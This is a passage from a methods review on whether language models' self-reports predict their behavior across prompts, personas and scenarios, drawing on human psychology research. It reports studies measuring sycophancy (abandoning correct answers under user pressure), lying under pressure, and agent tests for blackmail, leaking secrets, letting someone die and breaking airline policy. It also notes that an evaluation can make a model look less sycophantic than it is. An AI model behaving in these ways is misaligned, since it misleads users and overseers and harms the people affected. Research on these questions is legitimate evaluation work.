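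Experiments that try to change intentions also suggest that the relation across people can be stronger than the relation within one person. *Unveiling the Multidimensional Nature of the Intention–Behavior Gap* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2024) cites correlations of about .5 between intention and behavior across people. It also cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau of experiments on physical activity, in which a substantial increase in intention raised behavior by only .15 of a standard deviation. If the correlation of .5 measured the effect of changing an intention, raising intention by just .3 of a standard deviation would have been enough to change behavior that much. Perhaps the programs changed people's questionnaire answers more than their actual intentions. Or perhaps people who intend to exercise also tend to have the time, money and habits that make it easy, and a program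 that only changes intentions provides none of these.

### Consistency from one situation to another

Related research compared people's behavior across situations instead of comparing it with their questionnaire answers. Hartshorne and May (1928), in *Studies in Deceit*, gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal in classrooms, at home, in games and at parties. The correlation between one test of honesty and another averaged only about .23. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depends mostly on the situation and is not a general trait.

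Mischel and Peake (1982), in *Beyond déjà vu in the search for cross-situational consistency*, found even lower correlations for conscientiousness. They observed 63 students at Carleton College on 19 kinds of behavior, such as attending lectures and handing in work on time. The correlation between different kinds of behavior averaged .13, but the correlation between the same kind of behavior on some occasions and on others averaged .65. A student who was punctual for lectures in October was usually punctual in November too, but might well hand in essays late.

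These correlations are between-person, although psychologists describe the results as evidence about the consistency of individuals. Like the correlations between pledges and gifts, they depend on whether the children kept the same rank order from one test to another, not on how much each child's honesty changed.

Fleeson (2001), in *Toward a structure- and process-integrated view of personality*, measured how much each person's behavior varied. Several times a day for two or three weeks, students reported how talkative, organized or friendly they were being. A typical student showed almost the whole range of each trait, and for most traits one student's reports varied at least as much as different students' averages did. Yet the averages were very stable. Students' averages from one half of their reports correlated at around .9 with their averages from the other half.

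These findings are compatible. Suppose differences between people account for 30 percent of the variation in single reports. The correlation between two single reports from each person is then .30, but the correlation between two averages of 30 reports each is .93, because averaging cancels most of the momentary variation. Someone can therefore be reliably more talkative than a friend over a month and still be the quieter of the two on many evenings. Averaging can also raise attitude-behavior correlations by canceling momentary variation.

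### The closest design to testing one model

Suppose a researcher gives one language model the same questionnaire and the same task under 50 different system prompts, then correlates the two sets of scores. The closest human design is a diary study analyzed one person at a time, like McDonald's study of seven retirees. If she instead asks the model about 20 tendencies and gives it 20 matching tasks, her study is more like Hagger's, and some of the correlation may reflect habits that most models share. She can also measure variation from moment to moment, as Fleeson did, but she can't compute correlations like Hartshorne and May's from one model.

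Testing a model across prompts resembles a diary study except in what connects the self-report to the behavior. A participant in the snacking study who resolved at 2 p.m. to avoid sweets could remember the resolution at 4 p.m. A model that does the task in a new session normally has no memory of its self-report, so a correlation across the 50 prompts would arise because each prompt affected both sessions.

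The occasions also come from different sources. Inauen's participants reported on an ordinary week of their own lives, so how much their intentions varied was a fact about them. With a model, the researcher chooses the system prompts. If some describe reckless gamblers and others timid clerks, both sets of scores may spread widely and produce a high correlation. If the prompts are 50 rewordings of one bland instruction, the same model might hardly vary at all, and the correlation could be close to zero. Unlike Inauen, however, the researcher can assign the prompts at random and so find out what effect they have.

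## What varies when only one model is studied?

When a model's weights are fixed, its answers can differ only because the prompt text differs or because the software produces a different response to the same text. A reworded question, a new persona and a new situation all reach the model as different tokens, so the prompt is both the questionnaire and part of the respondent, as Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unsampled Truth*. The computation doesn't separate a change in how a question is asked from a change in who is answering it. The researcher has to make that distinction, and the meaning of a correlation across conditions depends on it.

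| What changes | Nearest human counterpart | What a correlation between self-report and behavior across it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Run, temperature or seed | Measurement error, such as a careless answer | Almost nothing, if the two come from separate sessions |
| Wording, option order and labels | Two versions of the same test | Chance, or a response bias that affects both scores |
| Task instruction or system prompt | Directions from an experimenter or employer | The model follows the instruction in both places |
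| Persona | An actor in a role, or a different person | An assigned character carries through to action |
| Language | A bilingual person taking a translated test | Differences between languages appear in both words and actions |
| Conversation history | An occasion, with memory of earlier ones | Self-report and behavior change together as a conversation develops |
| Situation described | A situation | The model's answers predict when it will act |

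### Runs, temperature and seeds

A seed is the starting number for the program that makes the random draws. Fixing the seed repeats the draws, but the response repeats only if the model, prompt and computation are also the same (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026). A model using a web browser may also behave differently because a page has changed.

At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, yet some variation remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which a Qwen model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This happens because servers process many users' requests together, and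 the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order can change a total slightly, which is enough to reverse a near tie between two tokens.

Temperature 0 also hides uncertainty. A model that gives "yes" a probability of .55 answers "yes" almost every time, just like a model that gives it .99. Correlating self-report with behavior across temperatures doesn't help either. A higher temperature moves both sets of probabilities toward an even split, so they can correlate for reasons unrelated to honesty or caution.

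Runs are more informative when the model gives its self-report and does the task in the same session. Its answer is then part of the prompt for the task, so runs that begin with a promise to be honest may continue more honestly. A correlation across such runs would measure the effect of making the promise.

Variation between runs can also help predict whether changing the text will change a model's answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of moral verdicts, found that the more a model's verdict on a dilemma varied from run to run, the more likely it was to change when researchers altered the dilemma (correlations of .23 to .49).

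### Wordings that should be equivalent

Psychologists check a test by giving it twice, or by giving two versions that should produce the same score. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) asks for both kinds of evidence before anyone describes a model's psychological tendencies. For a model, the second version paraphrases the question, reorders the answer options, or relabels them.

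If these changes are irrelevant to the researcher's question, the variation they cause is measurement error. It lowers reliability, the share of the variation in a score that is not error, and so weakens correlations across personas or scenarios. The classical formula is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of self-report × reliability of behavior)

If the true correlation is .60 and both scores have a reliability of .50, the observed correlation is .30. The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If a model favors whichever option comes first, and the researcher puts the honest option first in half of the conditions for both the questionnaire and the task, the two scores will rise and fall together because of the order alone.

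Averaging over wordings reduces this error, but repeating one wording does not. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula for the error that remains in an average. For one question and one model, it reduces to:

error variance = wording variance / number of wordings + run variance / total number of runs

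If the variance between wordings and the variance between runs of the same wording are both 4, 100 runs of one wording leave an error variance of 4.04, while ten runs of each of ten wordings leave 0.44.

### The Unsampled Truth

Schwager and colleagues compared the effect of switching between supposedly equivalent prompts with the effect of changing the persona. They gave 13 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, two questionnaires that use a five-point scale. The 44-item Big Five Inventory measures general personality, and the 27-item Short Dark Triad measures manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness.

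The researchers used five personas, including Antonia Crockett, a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography and yoga and puts off reviewing her finances. For each persona, they used five versions each of the persona's description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the option labels. The labels, for example, could be 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5. Combining the personas with all these versions gave 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts for each item.

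The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each option instead of sampling answers. They compared prompts by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move along the scale to turn one set of probabilities into the other. If one prompt puts all the probability on 3 and another puts it all on 4, the distance is 1. On the Big Five Inventory, the average distance between equivalent prompts, which should have produced the same answers, ranged from .50 of a scale step for one Ministral model to 1.05 steps for the smallest Qwen model.

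The researchers then calculated how much of the variation each part of the prompt explained. The artifact share is

artifact share = A / (A + P)

where P is the share of variation that the choice of persona explains and A is the sum of the shares for the other four parts. If P is 20 percent and A is 30 percent, the artifact share is 60 percent. It exceeded 50 percent for many items on the Big Five Inventory, even for some in models with 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item had an artifact share of 80 to 100 percent in most models. Task instructions and option labels usually moved answers more than paraphrases of the persona or the item.

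An artifact share above 50 percent is less extreme than it sounds, because the calculation compares four parts of the prompt with one, the persona. If all five mattered equally, the artifact share would be 80 percent. The share also depends on which personas are used. Antonia's hobbies reveal little about how callous she is, and a persona with a stronger character might have had a larger effect.

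The task instructions also differed somewhat in meaning. Under one, the model had to respond in a way that matched its description, while under another it only had to rate its agreement with a statement. This difference may explain some of the instructions' effect. The option labels are better evidence of error, since replacing 1–5 with A–E doesn't change the question's meaning. For these small models, a persona's score from a single prompt is a poor measure of the persona.

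### Larger models

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave the same two questionnaires to models of up to several hundred billion parameters. Larger models answered more consistently, but even above 400 billion parameters, their answers had standard deviations of more than 0.3 on the five-point scale. Paraphrasing the questions increased the variation in the four models above 50 billion parameters that the researchers tested this way.

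A model's size doesn't reliably predict how sensitive its answers are to prompt wording. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, under 30 system prompts that differed slightly in tone and phrasing. Relative to the differences between models, GPT-4o's answers varied much more than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its standard-prompt answer under 25 of the other 29 prompts. Most of these changes must have been small, because the standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

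Newer models have been more stable when they make decisions. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between treatments. When researchers reworded the phrases expressing the values at stake, the models departed from their usual decision less than 9 percent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3 percent for unchanged text. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine out of ten paraphrased dilemmas. Some of this stability may come from the format, since a choice between two options can stay the same while the probabilities behind it shift.

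Wording can also have a small average effect across models but larger effects on each one. Messing had several models judge the safety of other models' answers. Wording explained less than 0.5 percent of the variance in the average rating, but the combination of wording and judge explained 12.4 percent. A paraphrase can make one judge stricter and another more lenient. These effects can offset each other when averaged across judges, but not when a researcher studies only one.

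### Personas and languages

A model given different personas is still the same model, but researchers often treat the personas as different respondents, as Schwager and colleagues did with Antonia. Whether or not personas form a population, a correlation across them tests whether the model acts in keeping with the character it was assigned, not whether it describes itself accurately without one.

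Stable questionnaire scores do not show that a persona will behave consistently across situations. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), simulated patients' scores typically varied by only 2 to 4 percent of their average over 50 runs in five of six models. But *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) compares games that offer the same choices with different stories, such as a medical one, and the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behavior as the persona did. Personas affected behavior within a game, but the pattern rarely carried over to other games. A classifier used to recognize ten personas across games was right 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

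Researchers can write personas that more closely match the behavior being measured. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), each persona stated what the agent intended to do when a choice carried risk but didn't mention the foraging task that followed, so the study still tested whether the model carried an intention into a new setting. If the persona had described the right move in the task, a high correlation would mainly have shown that the model follows instructions.

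Changing the language of a questionnaire can change a model's scores. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine commercial models, five times each in Chinese and English. Repeated runs produced similar scores, but scores in Chinese tended to be higher for loyalty and respect for authority and lower for fairness and agreeableness than in English. The translation may be imperfect, or the language may evoke different social norms, and questionnaire scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing behavior in both languages would help, but a useful correlation would need many languages, because a correlation computed from only two points is always 1 or −1 if it is defined at all.

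### History and situation

Tosato and colleagues found that changing the order of the questions affected answers only if the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation. Keeping this history made answers more variable in models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues tested seven models and also found that history made answers more consistent. The greater consistency may only mean that a model matches its previous answers, as people sometimes do in interviews.

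Self-reports can stay the same while behavior changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with strongly expressed personas gave almost the same self-reports at turn 18 of a conversation as at turn 6, but observer ratings of persona expression fell. A single questionnaire at the start or end would not have shown this decline.

What it makes sense to do depends on the situation. If someone is truthful with a doctor and bluffs at poker, the difference does not show that their honesty was measured unreliably. Varying the situation tests whether the model acts differently when circumstances differ, and whether its self-reports predict how.

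The effect of a situation can depend on the persona. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) varied whether agents saw a link to a privacy policy. Agents with personas that emphasized security and privacy gave fake information at least 99 times out of 100, with or without the link. When the personas were specific to the scenario, all 100 agents gave fake information without the link, but only 21 did with it, close to the published result for people.

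### When is variation an error?

Whether a change counts as error or as part of the situation depends on what a study measures. Nguyen and Ahmad treated friendly and combative system prompts as noise because they wanted to measure cultural values. The change of tone moved one model, Mistral-7B, about as far on their map of values as some countries are from each other. In a study of agreeableness, a combative tone would be part of the situation, since people also respond differently to a hostile interviewer.

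Messing's rule treats prompts as interchangeable only if they have the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring, so letting a model reason before it answers creates a new condition. The rule doesn't settle every case, but it requires researchers to say in advance which changes they consider irrelevant. They can then check whether those changes have little effect and relevant ones have more. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), models predicted people's answers to some survey questions from the same people's answers to others. Rewording an instruction that told the models to be consistent made little difference, while telling them to be inconsistent pushed agreement with the real answers below chance.

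Tosato and colleagues suggest that models whose answers vary so much may lack the basis for consistent behavior. But their evidence is about self-reports, and a questionnaire can be unreliable even if behavior is stable. Wording affects people's answers too, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes, and Schwager and colleagues had no human comparison group. A better design averages over several wordings within each persona or situation before computing a correlation. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) does this for moral dilemmas, averaging over equivalent prompts before testing the effect of context.

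### One model and 30 scenarios

In a hypothetical study of honesty, a researcher asks a model how often it would tell a user about an error in its own work. She then tests it in 30 scenarios where it has made an error: ten typos, ten code bugs and ten wrong drug doses. The table gives the percentage of errors the model says it would report, then the percentage it actually reports.

| What she varies | Says / does | r |
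|---|---|---|
| Run | 80 / 60 on average | about 0 |
| Wording | formal 75 / 59, plain 80 / 62, chatty 85 / 59 | 0 |
| Persona | swindler 20 / 10, clerk 60 / 60, auditor 100 / 80 | .97 |
| Scenario | typos 70 / 90, bugs 80 / 30, doses 90 / 60 | −.50 |

The figures for runs, wordings and personas are averages over all 30 scenarios. To compare scenarios, she asks about each one separately, because a single general question would give her only one self-report for all 30, and she couldn't calculate a correlation from that.

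The correlation across runs is about zero, as with the 200 runs in the earlier example, because nothing connects the separate sessions, but the averages show a 20-point gap between the model's self-report and its behavior. The wordings move the self-report by up to 10 points and hardly affect behavior, so she should average over them. The correlation of 0 across wordings is no evidence that the self-report is wrong. The personas show that an assigned character affects both the model's questionnaire answers and its behavior in the tasks. The scenarios show that the model's answers are a poor guide to when it will be honest, since its self-report is highest for drug doses but it is most likely to report typos.

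If a researcher pooled the personas and scenarios, even the sign of the correlation would depend on which personas she chose. Suppose the correlation is .97 across persona averages and −.50 across scenarios within every persona. If personas account for 80 percent of the variation in both scores, the pooled correlation is .80 × .97 − .20 × .50 = .68. With milder personas that account for 20 percent, it is .20 × .97 − .80 × .50 = −.21.

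## Do one model's self-reports track its behavior from one condition to another?

Real studies of self-reports and behavior have found correlations almost as far apart as those in the hypothetical honesty study. One study, averaging over 11 models, found correlations of .67 for honesty and −.59 for implicit bias. To interpret these correlations, we need to know how the researchers created their conditions and scored the behavior.

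### Broad personality traits

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the Big Five Inventory, a self-control questionnaire, and tasks adapted from psychology that measure risk-taking, honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy (the tendency to give in to a user's opinion). Each model completed every questionnaire and task 27 times, three times with each combination of three ordinary system prompts and three temperatures. The researchers then tested whether each model's behavior changed with its trait scores. About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the direction that human research would predict, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

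Han and colleagues concluded that what models say about themselves is largely disconnected from what they do. The 27 conditions are weak evidence for this, because the models answered the questionnaires and did the tasks in separate sessions, and little changed between conditions except the random draws. As with the 200 runs paired by their place in a list, the correlations could have been small even if each model's average scores had described it perfectly. A test with personas is more informative. Telling models to be agreeable raised their agreeableness scores sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to users (0.03).

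### Questions about the exact behavior

Some of the same researchers suspected that using broad traits and separate sessions had hidden a real connection between self-reports and behavior. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They compared the Big Five Inventory with a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behavior, which asks about the behavior in the task itself. The questionnaire names a policy, such as a loss-averse strategy in a card game, and the model rates its attitude toward the policy, its intention to follow it, how much others expect the model to follow it (the subjective norm) and how able the model is to do so. Each task had two policies, each with its own questionnaire.

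| Task | What the model does | The two policies |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Chooses how many of 32 cards to flip, where more cards can win more but may include a loss card | Loss-averse, gain-seeking |
| Sycophancy | Answers 52 moral dilemmas, then answers again after the user suggests the opposite | Independent judgment, deferring when uncertain |
| Honesty | Answers 30 factual questions and rates its confidence twice | Calibrated confidence, keeping confidence stable |
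| Implicit bias | Sorts words such as "peace" and "violence" under group names such as "Black" and "White" | Unbiased sorting, fast intuitive sorting |

The researchers created conditions in two ways. The first used every combination of three bland system prompts, three temperatures and three seeds, which gave 27 conditions, or 54 with both policies. The second used 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower or a youth pastor who enjoys video games, which gave 60. The models did the task either after the questionnaire in the same session or in a new session, and they were not told to be consistent. The researchers scored how closely the behavior matched the policy in the questionnaire from 0 to 1, correlated this score with the self-report within each model, and then averaged the correlations over models.

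| Task and self-report scale | Same session, grid | Separate sessions, grid | Separate sessions, personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, attitude | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Sycophancy, intention | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Card game, intention | .22 | .12 | .10 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

By contrast, no Big Five trait correlated above .07 with honesty, sycophancy or the card game in the same session. The specific questionnaire averaged .40 across these three tasks, which Kocielnik and colleagues describe as similar to human correlations between intention and behavior, although the human figures come from comparing people with one another.

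### Priming or a shared cause

A correlation in the same session can come from context priming. The questionnaire is still in the prompt when the model does the task, so a passage about independent judgment can affect both the model's ratings and its later decisions. In a new session the questionnaire is gone, so any remaining correlation has to come from something both sessions share, such as the system prompt or the model's training. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the results for honesty and implicit bias as evidence that training shaped both what the models say and what they do.

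The priming is easy to see in the average sycophancy rates. The models gave in to the user on 0 percent of the dilemmas after a questionnaire about independent judgment, 43 percent after one about deferring when uncertain, and 55 percent with no questionnaire in the session. Three models, Qwen 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, reversed their behavior almost completely when the researchers moved the questionnaire to another session. A safety test that asks a model about its independence and then measures its sycophancy in the same conversation could therefore make the model look much less sycophantic than it is with ordinary users.

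Even the Big Five Inventory, which doesn't mention the tasks, affected behavior. After answering it, the models gave in on 17 percent of the dilemmas instead of 55, and flipped an average of 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. In the German snacking study, a week of repeated questions did not seem to change people's habits. The experiment on the models does not separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the model's own answers. A researcher could do that by keeping the questions in the conversation and changing the model's answers.

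Personas made the self-reports more repeatable. Across matched conditions, the correlation between openness scores from the two kinds of session was .01 with the grid and .61 with personas. For intention, the correlation rose from .53 to .67. But if a model's self-reports had failed to predict its behavior in separate sessions, they still failed with personas. This is a limited test of personas in general, because a career in discus throwing, for example, is weak evidence of whether someone will give in to a user or take risks at cards.

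### Two policies in one correlation

Much of the correlation in these results comes from the difference between the two policies. When Kocielnik and colleagues plotted the scores for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the points formed two clusters, one for each policy, with no gradual relation inside either. Two tight clusters push the correlation toward 1 or −1, much as two points would. Only the card game also showed a gradual rise within each policy.

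Suppose a model rates its intention to use independent judgment at 6 out of 7 and its intention to defer when uncertain at 3. It acts on the first intention whenever it resists the user and on the second whenever it gives in.

| When the model does the task | How often it gives in | Follows independent / deferring policy | r with intentions of 6 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each questionnaire | 0% / 40% | 100% / 40% | 1 |
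| In a new session | 45% | 55% / 45% | 1 |
| In a new session | 55% | 45% / 55% | −1 |

In a new session, the task is the same for both policies, so the two scores add up to 100 percent. If the model gives in 55 percent of the time instead of 45, the correlation changes from 1 to −1. With 27 slightly different points for each policy, the correlations would be less extreme, but the positions of the two clusters would still largely determine their signs. The average of −.07 for sycophancy could therefore combine clearly positive correlations for some models with clearly negative ones for others.

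The same arithmetic can explain the result for implicit bias. The models' sorting stayed stereotyped whichever policy the questionnaire named. If a model endorses unbiased sorting more strongly than intuitive sorting, its behavior matches the policy it endorses less, and the correlation is negative. The correlation then reflects a gap in levels like the one LaPiere found. It can arise without any effort to suppress bias, although Kocielnik and colleagues suggest a parallel with people who show more prejudice when they try hard to suppress it.

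To remove each policy's average effect, Kocielnik and colleagues also subtracted the scores under one policy from the scores under the other within each matched condition. They did this for self-reports and for raw behavior, then correlated the two differences. The correlation was .46 for the card game, −.02 for sycophancy and .16 for implicit bias, where the strong negative relation had disappeared. Even the .46 may partly reflect differences between models, because the researchers pooled 297 pairs from all 11 models. The check does not work for honesty, since its two policies are not opposites and no single measure of behavior covers both.

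The honesty result also depends heavily on a few models. In separate sessions, the correlations were .97 for Llama 3.3 70B, .95 for Qwen 235B and .86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but .15 or less for seven of the other eight models. The researchers averaged the correlations with Fisher's transformation, which gives extreme correlations more influence because it stretches the scale near 1 and −1. This gave .53, while a regression on the same data that comes close to a simple average gives .34.

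The two policies also complicate the comparison with the Big Five. The personality inventory has no questions about either policy, so a difference between the policies cannot raise its correlations. Openness scores under the grid were also almost unrepeatable, so they could hardly have predicted behavior in another session. Specific questions may well predict behavior better than broad traits, but the difference between .67 and .07 overstates how much specificity alone contributes.

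### Estimating both relations at once

Kocielnik and colleagues also estimated the relations within and between models together, using a regression named after the economist Yair Mundlak. Like the earlier calculation with the donors' pledges, it splits each self-report into the model's own average and the deviation from that average. Each part then gets its own slope:

y_mi = β₀ + β_within (x_mi − x̄_m) + β_between x̄_m + e_mi

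Here x_mi is the self-report of model m in condition i, x̄_m is that model's average self-report, y_mi is its behavior, and e_mi is the part of the behavior that the equation doesn't predict. β_within is the change in behavior when a model's self-report rises one unit above its own average. β_between is the difference in behavior between two models whose average self-reports are one unit apart. For the three donors, β_within is −1 and β_between is 1. An ordinary regression of gifts on pledges would combine them into a single slope of .60.

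The researchers standardized the scores, so the slopes below are in standard deviations. They also accounted for the dependence among scores from the same model. All results come from same-session tests.

| Task, self-report scale and conditions | β_within | β_between |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias, intention, grid | −.63 | −.03 |
| Sycophancy, intention, grid | .53 | .16 |
| Sycophancy, subjective norm, personas | .05 | .39 |
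| Card game, intention, grid | .30 | .24 |
| Card game, neuroticism, grid | −.05 | .63 |

For implicit bias, the scoring makes a slope near zero almost unavoidable, so the slope of −.03 is little evidence that models with stronger intentions to avoid bias are no more or less biased than others. If a model sorts words the same way under both policies, its two scores add up to 1 and their average is .5, however biased the model is. The results from separate sessions, where no policy preceded the task, fit this explanation. The between-model slopes for the card game, sycophancy and implicit bias were all .00 in those sessions, with both the grid and the personas.

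For sycophancy with personas, the subjective norm shows the opposite contrast. Models with higher average ratings of how much they were expected to follow the policies followed them more closely than other models did. But when one model's rating rose above its usual level, its behavior hardly changed (a slope of .05). The between-model slope can differ from zero here because some models followed the questionnaire's policy more closely than others. The slope of .05 does not contradict the earlier correlation of .47, which used intention and the grid.

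Neuroticism shows most clearly why the two slopes need separate estimates. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, models with higher average neuroticism flipped fewer cards than other models, as would be expected in people. But changes in one model's neuroticism score did not predict how many cards it flipped. With only 11 models, many between-model slopes are very imprecise. For conscientiousness and honesty, for example, the estimate was .68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.26 to 1.63.

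### Predicting behavior across situations

Another approach is to ask a model about many situations and test whether it can predict which ones it will behave worse in. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) did this with nine sets of tests covering factual knowledge, demographic bias, sycophancy, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and other harmful acts by AI agents. It compared 12 model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the others were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extra reasoning.

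In the sycophancy test, for example, each situation is an academic subject. A model answers multiple-choice questions, a user insists that a different option is correct, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer. The model also predicts this rate for each subject. A correlation across subjects measures whether the model gives in more often in the subjects where it predicted it would. Blandfort and Pawar computed such correlations for each model and set of tests, and averaged them.

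| Basis for the prediction | Average r |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| The same question about capable AI agents in general | .16 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test items | .24 |
| The same question, with the items, about capable AI agents in general | .28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the items | .35 |
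| Other models' measured behavior | .53 |

The .04 average counts undefined correlations as 0. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0 percent of the time in every subject, so its correlation is undefined, as it was for the donors who all pledged 50. Blandfort and Pawar scored these cases as 0 because a constant answer doesn't help rank situations. That is reasonable for a test of prediction, but it means that the average combines models that ranked the situations badly with models that made the same prediction for all of them.

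Constant behavior also makes a correlation impossible to compute, but Blandfort and Pawar removed these results instead of scoring them as 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for example, took none of the harmful actions in 24 scenarios that tested for blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die. A model that predicted 0 percent for every scenario would have been exactly right, but a correlation could not have shown this. They also removed results in which measurement error was too large for even a perfect predictor to do well.

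Models' self-reports track their behavior somewhat better when they have to choose between situations. When a model had to say in which of two described situations it was more likely to show the behavior, it could no longer answer 0 percent to everything, and the average correlation was .22. Blandfort and Pawar also had GPT-5.5 write new scenarios from the descriptions and measured each model's behavior in them. That behavior predicted the original test results with a correlation of only .14, so the models' answers were not unusually poor predictors compared with a small sample of behavior from similar scenarios.

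### Is a correct prediction self-knowledge?

Models share habits, as the students in Hagger's study did. If most models give in more easily in difficult subjects, any one of them can predict its own pattern from which subjects are difficult, without using any information specific to itself.

Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation across situations is particular to one model. They compared r_pool, the correlation between its behavior and the average behavior of other models, with c, the highest correlation that measurement error would allow:

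model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

If r_pool is .60 and c is .75, the share is 1 − .64, or .36. In the real data, the share was only about .04 for factual knowledge, because the same subjects were hard for the models. A model could therefore make excellent predictions about its factual knowledge without any self-knowledge, and a failure to show self-knowledge would be only weak evidence that the model lacked it. In tests of whether an airline agent breaks company policy, the share was about .97.

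The other comparisons give little evidence of self-knowledge. Models predicted their behavior about equally well whether the question was about themselves or about AI agents in general. When models were given the exact items, their answers correlated on average .27 with their own behavior and .25 with another model's. This comparison is fairer than the one between .24 and .35, because the .35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors.

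There may still be a small signal specific to the model. After the researchers controlled for other models' behavior, item-informed predictions still correlated at .12 with the model's own behavior (confidence interval .05 to .20). This could reflect self-knowledge or features of the items that the other models' average behavior didn't capture. In the two airline tests, the question about the model itself did better than the one about AI agents in general, with correlations of .11 against −.09 and .22 against .02. But other models' answers did about as well or better (.24 and .21), and each test had only seven situations.

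Seeing records of its past behavior does not give a model a special advantage in predicting its own behavior either. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the measured rates of their own behavior in other situations, the correlation between the models' predictions and their behavior was .19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, predicted the behavior better, with a correlation of .28.

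Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general did change the level of their answers. Their predictions of harmful behavior were 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower if they had seen the items. A uniform understatement would leave the correlation unchanged, as with the half-givers' shortfall.

Larger models' self-reports did not track their behavior detectably better. On the four sets of tests that Blandfort and Pawar used for this comparison, the correlation for self-reports was only .02 higher for the three frontier models than for the smaller ones, though the confidence interval (−.12 to .17) is compatible with a modest improvement. The researchers also fine-tuned four models, training them further on records of their own behavior. The models learned to predict the recorded behavior, but the training also changed how they behaved, so some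 of their predictions described their behavior before the training.

### Agreement with statements and later advice

Self-reports can also vary across the statements in a questionnaire. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned 155 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 requests for advice. In one, a user asks whether to book a cheap trip to Iceland, in a sale that ends in five minutes, before checking their savings and work schedule. The researchers asked 25 models to rate how far they agreed with each statement, then compared the ratings with how often the models' advice followed it.

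Most of the study compares models with one another, but an additional analysis tests, within each model, whether agreeing more with one statement than another means following it more often in advice. The relation was inconsistent, and negative for several traits. Taubenfeld and colleagues caution against treating the negative relations as stable. They interpret them as signs that the ratings do not predict the advice, rather than evidence that models reliably do the opposite of what they say.

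In some scenarios, almost anyone would advise against a tendency that is usually good, such as taking the other person's side when that person is causing serious harm. Such scenarios don't explain the weak link between self-reports and advice, because the researchers focused on scenarios in which fewer than 70 percent of human raters agreed on the better action. The link was even weaker when they included all the scenarios. They also made the models recommend one of two actions in no more than two sentences, because many would otherwise have endorsed both. The results may therefore not apply to the longer and more balanced advice that users often receive.

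### When preferences predict behavior

Narrow preferences may predict a model's behavior better than broad self-descriptions do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues tested whether five frontier models' stated preferences among a set of entities predicted their donation advice, refusals and task performance. Blandfort and Pawar count this among the studies in which stated preferences predicted behavior in particular settings, but object that such studies lack a baseline prediction made without data from the model under test. If most models prefer the same entities, another model's stated preferences might predict a model's advice as well as its own do.

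This objection concerns self-knowledge, but preferences can affect behavior without self-knowledge. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models did a task that led to a donation, and how long they kept at it depended on who would receive the money. Even if every model favored the same recipients, the difference in effort would matter to a user who expected equal effort for every recipient.

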